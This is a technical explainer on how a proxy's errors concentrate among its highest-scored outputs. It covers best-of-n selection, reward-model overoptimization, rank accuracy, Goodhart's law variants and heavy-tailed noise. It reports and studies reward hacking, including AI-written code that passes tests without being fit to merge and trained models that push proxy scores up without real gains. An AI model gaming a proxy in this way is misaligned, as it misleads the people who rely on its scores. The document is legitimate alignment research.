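# Detecting that a proxy's errors concentrate among its highest-scored outputs

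## What does it mean for errors to concentrate at the top?

A proxy is an easy measurement that stands in for a harder one. A school uses exam marks as a proxy for understanding, and a software team uses automated tests as a proxy for code that is fit to ship. The proxy score (S) is the number someone uses to rank the candidates. The true value (R) is what that person actually wants, and it can be learned only from labels that take more effort to collect, such as a specialist's verdict on each answer. Scores and true values differ in ordinary work. For example, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, found AI-written code that passed its tests but was not good enough to merge.

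Whether disagreement between S and R does harm depends on where it occurs, because people who rank candidates by a score usually use only the ones at the top, and those include overrated candidates as well as good ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where every bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest bid tends to come from someone who guessed too high. "Errors concentrate at the top" can describe several situations of this kind, and selection backfires in only one of them.

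### Reward models and preference labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number for how good the output is. Developers train it on preference labels. For each label, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training language models with human feedback uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The labeller picks an answer explaining that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones over one that says only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

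The usual training rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers A, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labellers' choices as well as possible.

A preference label does not measure an answer's true value. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. A serious effort to collect preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but the finished reward model can then score any number of new outputs at little further expense.

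### Selecting by the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs for a prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. OpenAI's 2022 explanation of the method, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, gives the example of WebGPT, a question-answering model that could browse the web. Choosing the highest-scored of 64 answers worked better than training the model by reinforcement learning.

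That second approach is training against a reward model. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and the standard measure of drift is the KL divergence. For an original distribution p and a new one q, it is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose one output in 24 is excellent and a system returns only the excellent ones. Each is then 24 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log 24, about 3.2 nats.

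Best-of-n moves the distribution too, by at most

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 the bound is 4.16 − 0.98, again about 3.2 nats, so best-of-64 is at most about as severe a filter as keeping the top twenty-fourth. Many papers, and OpenAI's explanation, gave this formula as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. For example, a model might answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1 scoring higher. For any n, selection can at most return 1 every time, which doubles that answer's probability. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when n draws almost never contain the same output twice, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of multiple-choice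 letters.

Training can optimize a proxy much further than best-of-n can. OpenAI reported that its summarization models typically reached around 10 nats before true value began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to match that. Optimizing past this point is usually called overoptimization, as in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The proxy score keeps rising while true value stalls and then drops, so true value follows an inverted U.

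### Scores without a unit

When a proxy is a reward model, its error can't be meaningfully defined as S − R. If an answer scores 7.3 and an expert marks it correct, there is no error to compute, because the score has no absolute meaning. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference, as Lambert notes. One could even add 5 to all the scores for one prompt and 50 to all the scores for another, and the model would fit its labels equally well. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes such scores as unbounded and difficult to interpret, and adds that they give no trusted threshold above which an answer counts as good.

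One remedy is to put scores on a common scale before comparing them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) did this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the original model's outputs averaged zero, and by rescaling them. This suited the experiment because the true value was itself the score of a larger reward model.

The other remedy is to ignore the units and keep only the order of the scores. Best-of-n uses only this order, so exponentiating every score makes the gaps at the top enormous but doesn't change which output wins. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues similarly that a reward model learned for choosing outputs only needs to be correct up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change of scale that preserves the order.

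Ranks don't capture everything that affects training. Under the KL penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(S/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so a few very high scores can matter more than their ranks suggest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output with a mediocre score can also stall training if that score is above the model's starting average. In best-of-n with a large n, the draw would nearly always include a higher-scored output, which would be selected instead.

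### The calibration curve

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of best-of-n on score ranks. An output's score rank u is its position among outputs for the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true value of outputs at rank u. If the true value R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then Q(0.99) = 0.8 means that answers at the 99th percentile of scores are right 80% of the time.

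The winner of a best-of-n draw ranks below u only if all n outputs do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average true value of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

With n = 1, every rank counts equally and V is the plain average over the pool. With n = 64, half of all winners rank above 0.989 and only about one in 850 ranks below 0.9, so the bottom nine-tenths of the curve has almost no effect on V.

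Tail excess is the average true value of the outputs in a chosen top share of the proxy's ranking minus the average over all outputs. When it is negative, an output picked from the top is worse, on average, than one picked at random. Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. The top one per cent of answers was correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average when the model received both the problem and the answer, but 3.1 points less often than average when it received only the answer.

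### Shrinkage, plateau and fall

Suppose an output's score S equals its true value R plus independent noise, and that R and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues give the formula for this case. An output's expected lead over the average in true value is its lead in score multiplied by Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(noise)), which here is one half. An output that scores 1 point above average is therefore 0.5 better on average, and one that scores 3 points above is 1.5 better. The expected overstatement, S − R, grows from 0.5 to 1.5, so errors do concentrate at the top. Choosing the highest scorer is still best, because it has the highest expected true value, but shrinkage makes its expected lead over the average smaller than its score suggests.

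In a plateau, the curve rises and then flattens. Beyond some rank, a higher score gives no further information about true value, so going from 64 draws to 1,000 uses more compute with no gain in true value.

A fall in the curve, where the outputs at the very top are worse than those a little below them, is the pattern that harms selection. An extra draw changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, so the new winner always ranks higher than the old one. That swap can reduce the average true value only if Q decreases somewhere, as it does here near the top. Once n is large enough for most swaps to happen in the falling stretch, true value declines as n grows, which is a downturn.

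The harm from a fall depends on its depth. Suppose 60% of the answers in a pool are correct, and the curve peaks at 90% before slipping to 80% at the extreme top. Heavy selection still beats a random pick comfortably, though drawing fewer answers would do better. If the curve drops to 60%, heavy selection does no better than a random pick, and below 60% it does worse. Tail excess, taken over a narrow enough top share, turns negative only in that last case. A negative tail excess therefore proves that the curve falls somewhere, but a positive one does not rule out a fall.

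Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true value can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. The rise followed by a fall is the misleading one in practice, because a trial run with a small n looks like a success.

### Ten answers in a thousand

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a question and 600 are correct. Among answers that rank high but not at the very top, nine in ten are correct, so we would expect nine correct answers in the top ten, but a check finds only three. The six missing correct answers lower overall correctness by 0.6 points, from 60.6% to 60.0%, a change that would be easy to miss. The tail excess for the top one per cent is 30% − 60%, or −30 points.

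Best-of-n sampling from a large pool with the same profile picks a winner from the top one per cent whenever at least one of the n draws lands there, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Such a winner is right 30% of the time rather than the expected 90%, so the loss in accuracy is 60 percentage points multiplied by that probability.

| n | Winners from the top 1% | Correctness lost |
|---|---|---|
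| 1 | 1% | 0.6 points |
| 8 | 7.7% | 4.6 points |
| 64 | 47% | 28 points |
| 256 | 92% | 55 points |

The row for n = 1 repeats the overall average. At n = 64, nearly all the remaining winners come from ranks where 90% of answers are right, so best-of-64 is correct about 62% of the time. It uses 64 times as much computing as taking the first answer and gains two percentage points. At n = 256, accuracy is about 35%, far worse than taking the first answer.

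Finding this out in advance requires labels on the highest-scored outputs. A team might have a few hundred labels it trusts, and if it uses 300 on answers picked at random, about three will fall in the top one per cent. Even ten labels there can show that something has gone wrong without showing whether accuracy has fallen to the average or below it. If the true rate were 90%, three or fewer of the ten answers would be right about once in 100,000 tries, so a result of three all but excludes that rate. But if the top were merely average, at 60%, three or fewer would be right about once in 18 tries. Poor accuracy at the top also seems to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues found a negative tail excess in six of 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, all six in code writing. The practical question is how to tell, with a few hundred reliable labels, whether a given proxy shows shrinkage, a plateau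 or a fall.

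## Would an average accuracy figure reveal the problem?

Most evaluations of reward models report rank accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that the model puts in the right order. It is popular partly because, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes, it requires only preference labels, not true values. A high rank accuracy does not rule out a fall at the top of the calibration curve, because very few of the pairs include outputs from the top.

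### Rank accuracy is a test of best-of-2

The formula for V(n), the average true value of best-of-n, weights each score rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 2 the weight is 2u, so the top rank has a weight of 2 and the middle rank has a weight of 1.

Rank accuracy is tied to this mild case. Suppose a share μ of the answers to a prompt is correct. Two random answers are both correct with probability μ², and then best-of-2 can't go wrong. With probability 2μ(1 − μ) one is right and one is wrong, and best-of-2 returns the right one only if the reward model orders the pair correctly. Call the probability of that A, the rank accuracy. Then

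V(2) = μ² + 2μ(1 − μ)A

Two reward models with the same A on the same pool therefore do equally well at best-of-2, but they can differ greatly at best-of-64. The top 1% of ranks carries 2% of the weight at n = 2, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64.

The earlier pool of 1,000 answers had 400 wrong ones, seven of them in the top ten. Of all the pairs that match a right answer with a wrong one, 7/400, or 1.75%, include one of those seven. Best-of-64 loses 28 points, but the reward model's rank accuracy drops by only 1.75 points even if it misorders every one of those pairs.

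Gui and colleagues derive a companion formula for the gain from one more draw:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

Each small rise or fall in the curve at rank u counts in proportion to uⁿ(1 − u), the chance that the highest-scored output so far ranks below u and the new output ranks above it. This weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so going from one draw to two depends mostly on the slope around the median, and going from 64 to 65 depends mostly on the slope around the 98th percentile. A good rank accuracy is evidence that the curve rises through the middle.

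### Training shifts the weight upward too

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out the corresponding weights for ideal training under a KL penalty of strength β. Their Theorem 1 rests on two assumptions. For every prompt, the true values of the starting model's outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy is a fixed rearrangement of those values: a function f turns each true value into one score, and the scores also spread evenly between 0 and 1. An output's score is then the same number as its score rank u, and the trained model's average true value is

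∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here f⁻¹(u), the calibration curve, is the true value of outputs with score u. Rank u gets weight proportional to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of ranks gets about 63% of the weight and the top one per cent about 10%. For small β, the weights nearly match those of best-of-n with n = 1/β, so at β = 1/64 the top one per cent has 47% of the weight, as it does in best-of-64.

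The fixed rearrangement leaves out noise, since two outputs of equal true value always get the same score. The weighting still holds without that assumption, because the trained model's probabilities depend only on the scores, and Q(u) can replace f⁻¹(u). The assumption that scores are evenly spread matters more, because a real reward model may score a handful of outputs far above the rest, and those outputs would then get more weight than the formula gives them. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which an actual run may never reach.

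Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to compare proxies that reverse the order of the best outputs with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. The KL divergence depends only on β, so at a given β every proxy moves the model equally far. When the proxy reversed the best outputs, the win rate looked acceptable at small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. When the proxy ordered only the top 10% correctly, the win rate quickly approached the best achievable at moderate KL divergence.

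Putting numbers into the formula shows how far rank accuracy and the outcome can diverge. The win rate below is the chance that the trained model's output is better than a random output from the starting model. Under the theorem's assumptions, it equals the average true value. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.9 nats at β = 0.02.

| Proxy | Rank accuracy | Win rate, β = 0.1 | Win rate, β = 0.02 |
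|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in order | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Bottom half reversed | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| Top half reversed | 75% | 60% | 52% |
| Top tenth reversed | 99% | 89% | 92% |
| Bottom nine-tenths reversed | 19% | 64% | 97% |

The two proxies with 75% rank accuracy would tie on a benchmark of random pairs, but training on one works as well as training on the true reward, while training on the other is barely better than no training. The proxy in the last row is unlike any real reward model, but under strong optimization it overtakes a proxy that orders 99% of pairs correctly.

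Reversing the top tenth does limited damage here because even the worst output in it beats 90% of the pool. A negative tail excess requires poor outputs to reach the top, which a reversal within the best tenth cannot cause.

### Accuracy among strong and weak answers

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for strong and weak answers. Their proxies were rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a given prompt. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone, then refined it by comparing pairs of answers from a good model or a better one ("great" in the paper's terms) to identify what distinguished them.

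The test used 1,000 training prompts and measured how often a rubric preferred the same answer as GPT-4.1, which acted as judge. Pairs of answers for the high-reward region came from Qwen3-8B, and pairs for the low-reward region came from Qwen3-8B-Base, a weaker model. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the weaker model's answers to Qwen3-8B's on a set of general prompts, after the weaker model was trained against each rubric.

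| Rubric | Accuracy, high-reward | Accuracy, low-reward | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

Ties probably explain some of the gap between the 40.3% accuracy and the 50% expected from a coin toss, because the researchers counted ties as errors and two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria. This matters for the shape of the curve, since ties at the top flatten it and only wrong orderings bend it down. Strong answers may also be harder for any judge to tell apart, including GPT-4.1, which both wrote the rubrics and decided which answer was better. The regions depend on which model wrote the answers, so the high-reward figure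 doesn't measure accuracy among the outputs that the rubric scored highest.

Comparing one good pair with one great pair supports the theory. The great pair gave lower accuracy on weak answers but higher accuracy on strong ones, and the model trained with it was better. The bottom two rows contradict the theory, though by margins small enough to be chance. Averaging the two accuracy columns also ranks all five rubrics in the same order as the high-reward column does. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that accuracy at the top predicts training results better than average accuracy does.

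### What a benchmark score counts

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), gives each prompt a chosen answer and a rejected one. A reward model earns a point when it scores the chosen answer higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Its final score is an unweighted average over six domains. The best reward model tested averaged 84%, with domain scores ranging from 66% for checking precise instructions to 98% for spotting off-topic answers.

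These answers come from 20 models and some human writers, not from sampling one language model on one prompt, and researchers produced some of the factually wrong ones by instructing a model to make subtle mistakes. The test might therefore miss a flaw that a reward model scores very highly but that appears in only one output in a hundred. If the three wrong answers in each set were random draws, only about 3% of the sets would contain that flaw.

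Most benchmark questions also have a clearly best answer, whereas many of the top answers in a strong model's pool may be equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models can separate good responses from bad and still be oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good responses. *RewardBench 2* tests for this problem in one domain, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

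*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models under conditions closer to those of selection. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 32 answers from the same model to each of 2,555 prompts, with automatic checks of correctness. Frick, Li and colleagues measured rank accuracy on five sampled pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. They also plotted how often the selected answer was correct as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On the coding task, this rate peaked and then fell within that range for many reward models. Gui and colleagues later found their six negative tail excesses in the same coding data.

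### What the score predicts

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of moderate selection well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, and average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average task performance. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The highest-scored of 16 answers also falls below the top 1% of the score distribution about 85% of the time, so the result provides little evidence about selection from hundreds of answers.

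The results differed in training, where Malik and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train one language model against 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different base models. In those cases, several of the benchmark's top scorers produced little or no improvement. The researchers call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training.

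Frick and colleagues trained a language model with each of nine reward models, then had people judge the results. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Its highest-scored answer to each prompt became the chosen answer for DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In 12,190 blind votes, the trained models received ratings between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

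Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings better than any other metric, with a correlation of about 0.8. It predicted them best when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy near its weakest category of prompt instead of its average accuracy. Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the ratings, but the researchers had picked popular reward models that already scored well on that benchmark, so the remaining differences may have meant little. All of these correlations also come from a small sample of nine reward models and one starting model.

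A narrow range of scores is also a problem in *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Nearly all the reward models scored between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, and verdict accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with results after training. Counting a verdict as correct only when its reasoning also passed a check raised the correlations above 0.92. The comparison included the paper's own reward models, which were built with that check in mind, so the gain might be smaller for other reward models.

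*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tries to improve rank accuracy by ignoring mistakes that should do little harm in training. An answer that scores below the language model's current average generally loses probability, so it hardly matters if the reward model misorders it. The paper's harm-aware accuracy counts a mistake only when a rejected answer outscores both the preferred answer and that average. A second version gives more weight to answers the language model is likely to write.

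The researchers trained four small language models against 13 reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true values. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true value better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less true value. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

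Harm-aware accuracy leaves out errors at the bottom, but it still counts an error just above the average as much as one at the extreme top. The paper itself suggests two other reasons for the weak correlations: rankings give only coarse information about true value, and benchmarks lack many of the relevant prompts and answers.

### When one figure is enough

Average accuracy works as well as it does because the same noise often spoils both the middle and the top of a ranking. Suppose again that a score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Rank accuracy A then fixes how much of an output's lead in score is real:

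Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(noise)) = sin²(π(A − ½))

The shrinkage is one half when A = 75%, as in the earlier example, and about 0.9 when A = 90%. The calibration curve never falls in this case, and a team that knew the proxy's errors were of this sort would need no labels for the highest-scored outputs.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether more accurate proxies give better results. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies. More accurate proxies tended to give better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But several proxies gave results far from what their accuracy predicted. With one reward model as the truth, true value hardly dropped as selection grew stronger, while with another it declined for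 nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also varied the true quality of the answers in the test pairs. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the preferred answer was among the best and the rejected one was middling. For best-of-n, it predicted results best when the preferred answer was middling and the rejected one was poor. Best-of-n heavily weights the top ranks by proxy score, not by true quality, and scoring a poor answer above a decent one is the kind of mistake that puts bad outputs in those ranks.

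Another option is to measure accuracy on the outputs that training actually produces. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a small language model by checking all 25,600 answers from each training run against an answer key. The paper's reward separated right answers from wrong with an AUROC of 0.956, so a random right answer outscored a random wrong one about 96% of the time. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, even as the answers changed. The answer key made this check practical, but most tasks that need a reward model don't have one.

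Average accuracy was mostly a useful indicator in the pools that Gui and colleagues studied. When the Tulu reward model was given answers without their problems, its tail excess turned negative and its rank accuracy fell from 74% to 58%. Across their 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, rank accuracy predicted which pairings would benefit from a limit on n about as well as tail excess did. There were exceptions in their simulations, including one where the noise was largest for the worst outputs and true value fell as n grew, even though rank accuracy was 83%.

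## What makes errors gather at the top?

The simplest account of a proxy's errors treats the score S as the true value R plus random noise. An output can then score high because it is good, because the noise raised its score, or both. The explanation for the highest scores depends on how often the noise takes extreme values and on whether bad outputs get noisier scores than good ones.

### How much of a high score is real

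Measure scores and true values from their averages, and suppose that R and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b. An output that scores s could have any true value r, with noise making up the remaining s − r. The probability of that split is proportional to

e^(−r²/2a) · e^(−(s−r)²/2b)

The most likely split makes r²/a + (s − r)²/b as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives r/a = (s − r)/b, so the score divides between true value and noise in proportion to their variances. The product of the two curves is itself a normal curve, whose peak is also its mean, and so

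E[R | S = s] = s · a/(a + b)

This is the shrinkage formula, which halves any lead in score when the two variances are equal. With both variances at 1, the highest-scored of 64 draws is about 1.7 better than average, and the highest-scored of 1,000 is about 2.3 better. Because the formula is a straight line with a positive slope, increasing the number of draws never lowers the expected quality of the highest-scored one.

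True values are often not normally distributed. For example, an answer that is simply right or wrong has only two possible values. Gui and colleagues proved that if the noise is normal and independent of R, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of R. The curve's slope at score s is Var(R | S = s)/Var(noise), which can't be negative. The curve also never falls for any independent noise whose density has a concave logarithm, meaning that each equal step outward cuts the density by at least as large a factor as the step before. For any other noise, some mixture of good and bad outputs produces a curve that falls somewhere.

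### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures behind it into four kinds.

Regressional effects come from noise. Of two equally good answers, a reward model gives a higher score to the one whose phrasing happens to raise its score, so the top-scored answer tends to be worse than its score suggests. Extremal effects occur when selection reaches outputs unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. For example, a reward model trained on answers of one or two paragraphs may have learned that longer is better and so give its top score to a rambling ten-page answer.

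Causal effects occur when someone's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, answers with citations may tend to be right because careful writers add citations, but a developer who instructs a language model to add them raises the scores without making the answers more accurate. Adversarial effects involve another party with different aims. For example, a contractor who is paid based on the reward model's scores might learn which phrases it overrates.

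Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, so best-of-n sampling from a fixed language model is open to both. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable, since no proxy is exact. It is mild when the noise is normally distributed, but with some other noise distributions it can cancel the whole benefit of selection.

### Heavy-tailed noise

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold t changes as t rises. The change depends on the tail of the noise, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

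About one in 43 normally distributed errors above 3 standard deviations is also above 4, and about one in 110 of those above 4 is also above 5. Each further point of error is less likely than the last, so at very high scores an extra point is more likely to come from true value. If the chance of an error above t is instead 1/t², then 83% of the errors above 10 are also above 11, and 98% of those above 100 are also above 101. Errors one point larger are then almost as common, so an enormous score most likely comes from an ordinary output with one enormous error.

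Kwa and colleagues proved a theorem for each case, assuming that true value and noise are independent.

- With heavy-tailed noise, the average true value of the accepted outputs returns to the average of the whole pool as t grows. The noise must be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them is almost always responsible by itself. True value must also have a finite mean and a tail lighter than the noise's by somewhat more than a factor of t.
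- With light-tailed noise, the average true value of the accepted outputs grows without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. The chance that an error above t is also above t + 1 must shrink to zero. Normal noise of any size meets this condition, so even a very noisy proxy can be pushed as far as one likes.

Heavy tails also make the usual safeguard in training, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, ineffective. Suppose one output in t² scores above t, and training raises that share to 10/t. The average score then rises by about 10 points or more. At t = 100, the share goes from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and the KL divergence is about 0.6 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the share goes from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, and the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. It keeps shrinking as t grows. If the original share above t were e^(−t) instead, raising it to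 10/t would always produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

A model with almost no KL divergence from the original writes almost the same outputs. If true value is light-tailed, the model's average true value therefore barely changes, but its average score can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, because the trained model ends up about as good as the original.

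The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both keep growing. The problem cannot occur if the score is bounded, and the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. The result also depends on the units of the score, since exponentiating a normally distributed score makes it heavy-tailed.

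### What an extreme score is evidence of

In many tasks true value has an upper limit, because an answer can't be better than correct. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer that scores 10 is then either correct with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. If errors of 9 are far more common than errors of 10, the score is strong evidence that the answer is correct. If the two are about equally common, it is hardly evidence of anything. With p for the density of the noise, Bayes' rule gives

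odds of being correct at score s = odds in the whole pool × p(s − 1)/p(s)

The table applies this to a pool in which 60% of answers are correct. The Laplace distribution's density falls by a constant factor, here e, with each step outward. The heavy-tailed example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls as a power of the error.

| Score | Correct, normal noise | Correct, Laplace noise | Correct, heavy-tailed noise |
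|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 87% | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 61% |

With normal noise, the ratio p(s − 1)/p(s) grows without limit as the score s rises, so an answer with an extreme score is almost certainly correct. With Laplace noise, the ratio is always e, so a score of 100 is no stronger evidence of correctness than a score of 1. With heavy-tailed noise, the ratio falls back toward 1, so an answer with an extreme score is about as likely to be correct as one picked at random.

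Gui and colleagues proved that the same three regimes hold for any true value with an upper and a lower limit. As n grows, the true value of the best-of-n output approaches the maximum under normal noise, levels off between the average and the maximum under Laplace noise, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier found the plateau and the return to average for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their rule of thumb, drawn from the heavy-tailed case, is that even if proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.99 over the whole pool, one should not select a smaller share than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

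The downturn can come early. Gui and colleagues calculated that when the noise follows a t-distribution and is large compared with the spread in true values, the best n is about 11 with three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 with five. More noise lowers the peak but hardly changes the n at which it occurs. They also simulated pools of 512 candidates, with true values spread evenly over a fixed range. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, true value eventually fell at every level of correlation they tried. In the heaviest-tailed case, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from 12 draws to 32. With 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

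A rare fault is enough to put a proxy in the heavy-tailed regime. Suppose the noise is normal except for one output in 10,000, which gets an extreme score unrelated to its quality. Best-of-64 would include such an output on about 0.6% of prompts, and best-of-10,000 on about 63%. So, as Gui and colleagues note, a curve that rises across a whole pool may still fall at larger n.

### A limit on how far best-of-n can go

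The trick that defeats the KL penalty relies on making one-in-a-trillion outputs vastly more common. Best-of-n can't do that, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound from this difference. If the chance of a score beyond t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K, the selected output's average score exceeds the pool's by an amount of order (log n)^(1/θ) at most. A θ of 2 corresponds to tails like the normal distribution's, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. With θ = ½, going from 64 draws to 4,096 roughly quadruples the bound.

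They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart under such tails. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in probability more heavily, limits training in a similar way.

Both results limit only the proxy score, and a modest score doesn't guarantee a good output. Noise whose tail falls as e^(−√t) satisfies the bound with θ = ½, but it also belongs to Gui and colleagues' heavy-tailed regime. With this noise, the winning score would grow slowly, and the winner's true value would still return to the average.

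### When bad outputs get noisier scores

All three regimes assume that good and bad outputs get the same noise. If bad outputs have more variable scores, even normal noise can make selection backfire.

Suppose half the answers in a pool are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Of the answers that score 2, 69% are correct, but this falls to 60% at a score of 3, 37% at 4 and 12% at 5. An answer that scores 5 is probably wrong because 5 is four standard deviations above the average for correct answers but only 3.3 above the average for wrong ones.

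Gui and colleagues proved more generally that when the noise is normal but its spread depends on the true value, the winner's true value approaches that of the noisiest kind of output as the number of draws, n, grows. In the logarithm of the density, the coefficient of s² depends on the spread, where s is the score, while the true value affects only the coefficient of s, so the spread matters more at extreme scores. In their simulations of up to 512 draws with noisier bad outputs, the winner's true value peaked and then fell in four of six cases, with peaks at 4, 6, 12 and 32 draws. In the worst case, it ended up below that of a random pick. When the good outputs were noisier, the winner's true value was highest at 512 draws in all six cases.

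Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one. The highest of n normal draws is typically near the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of wrong answers. The two leaders draw level when

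μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean score and wrong answers have the larger spread of scores. The difference in means matters most with few draws, so selection helps, but the difference in spreads matters more as the number of draws grows large.

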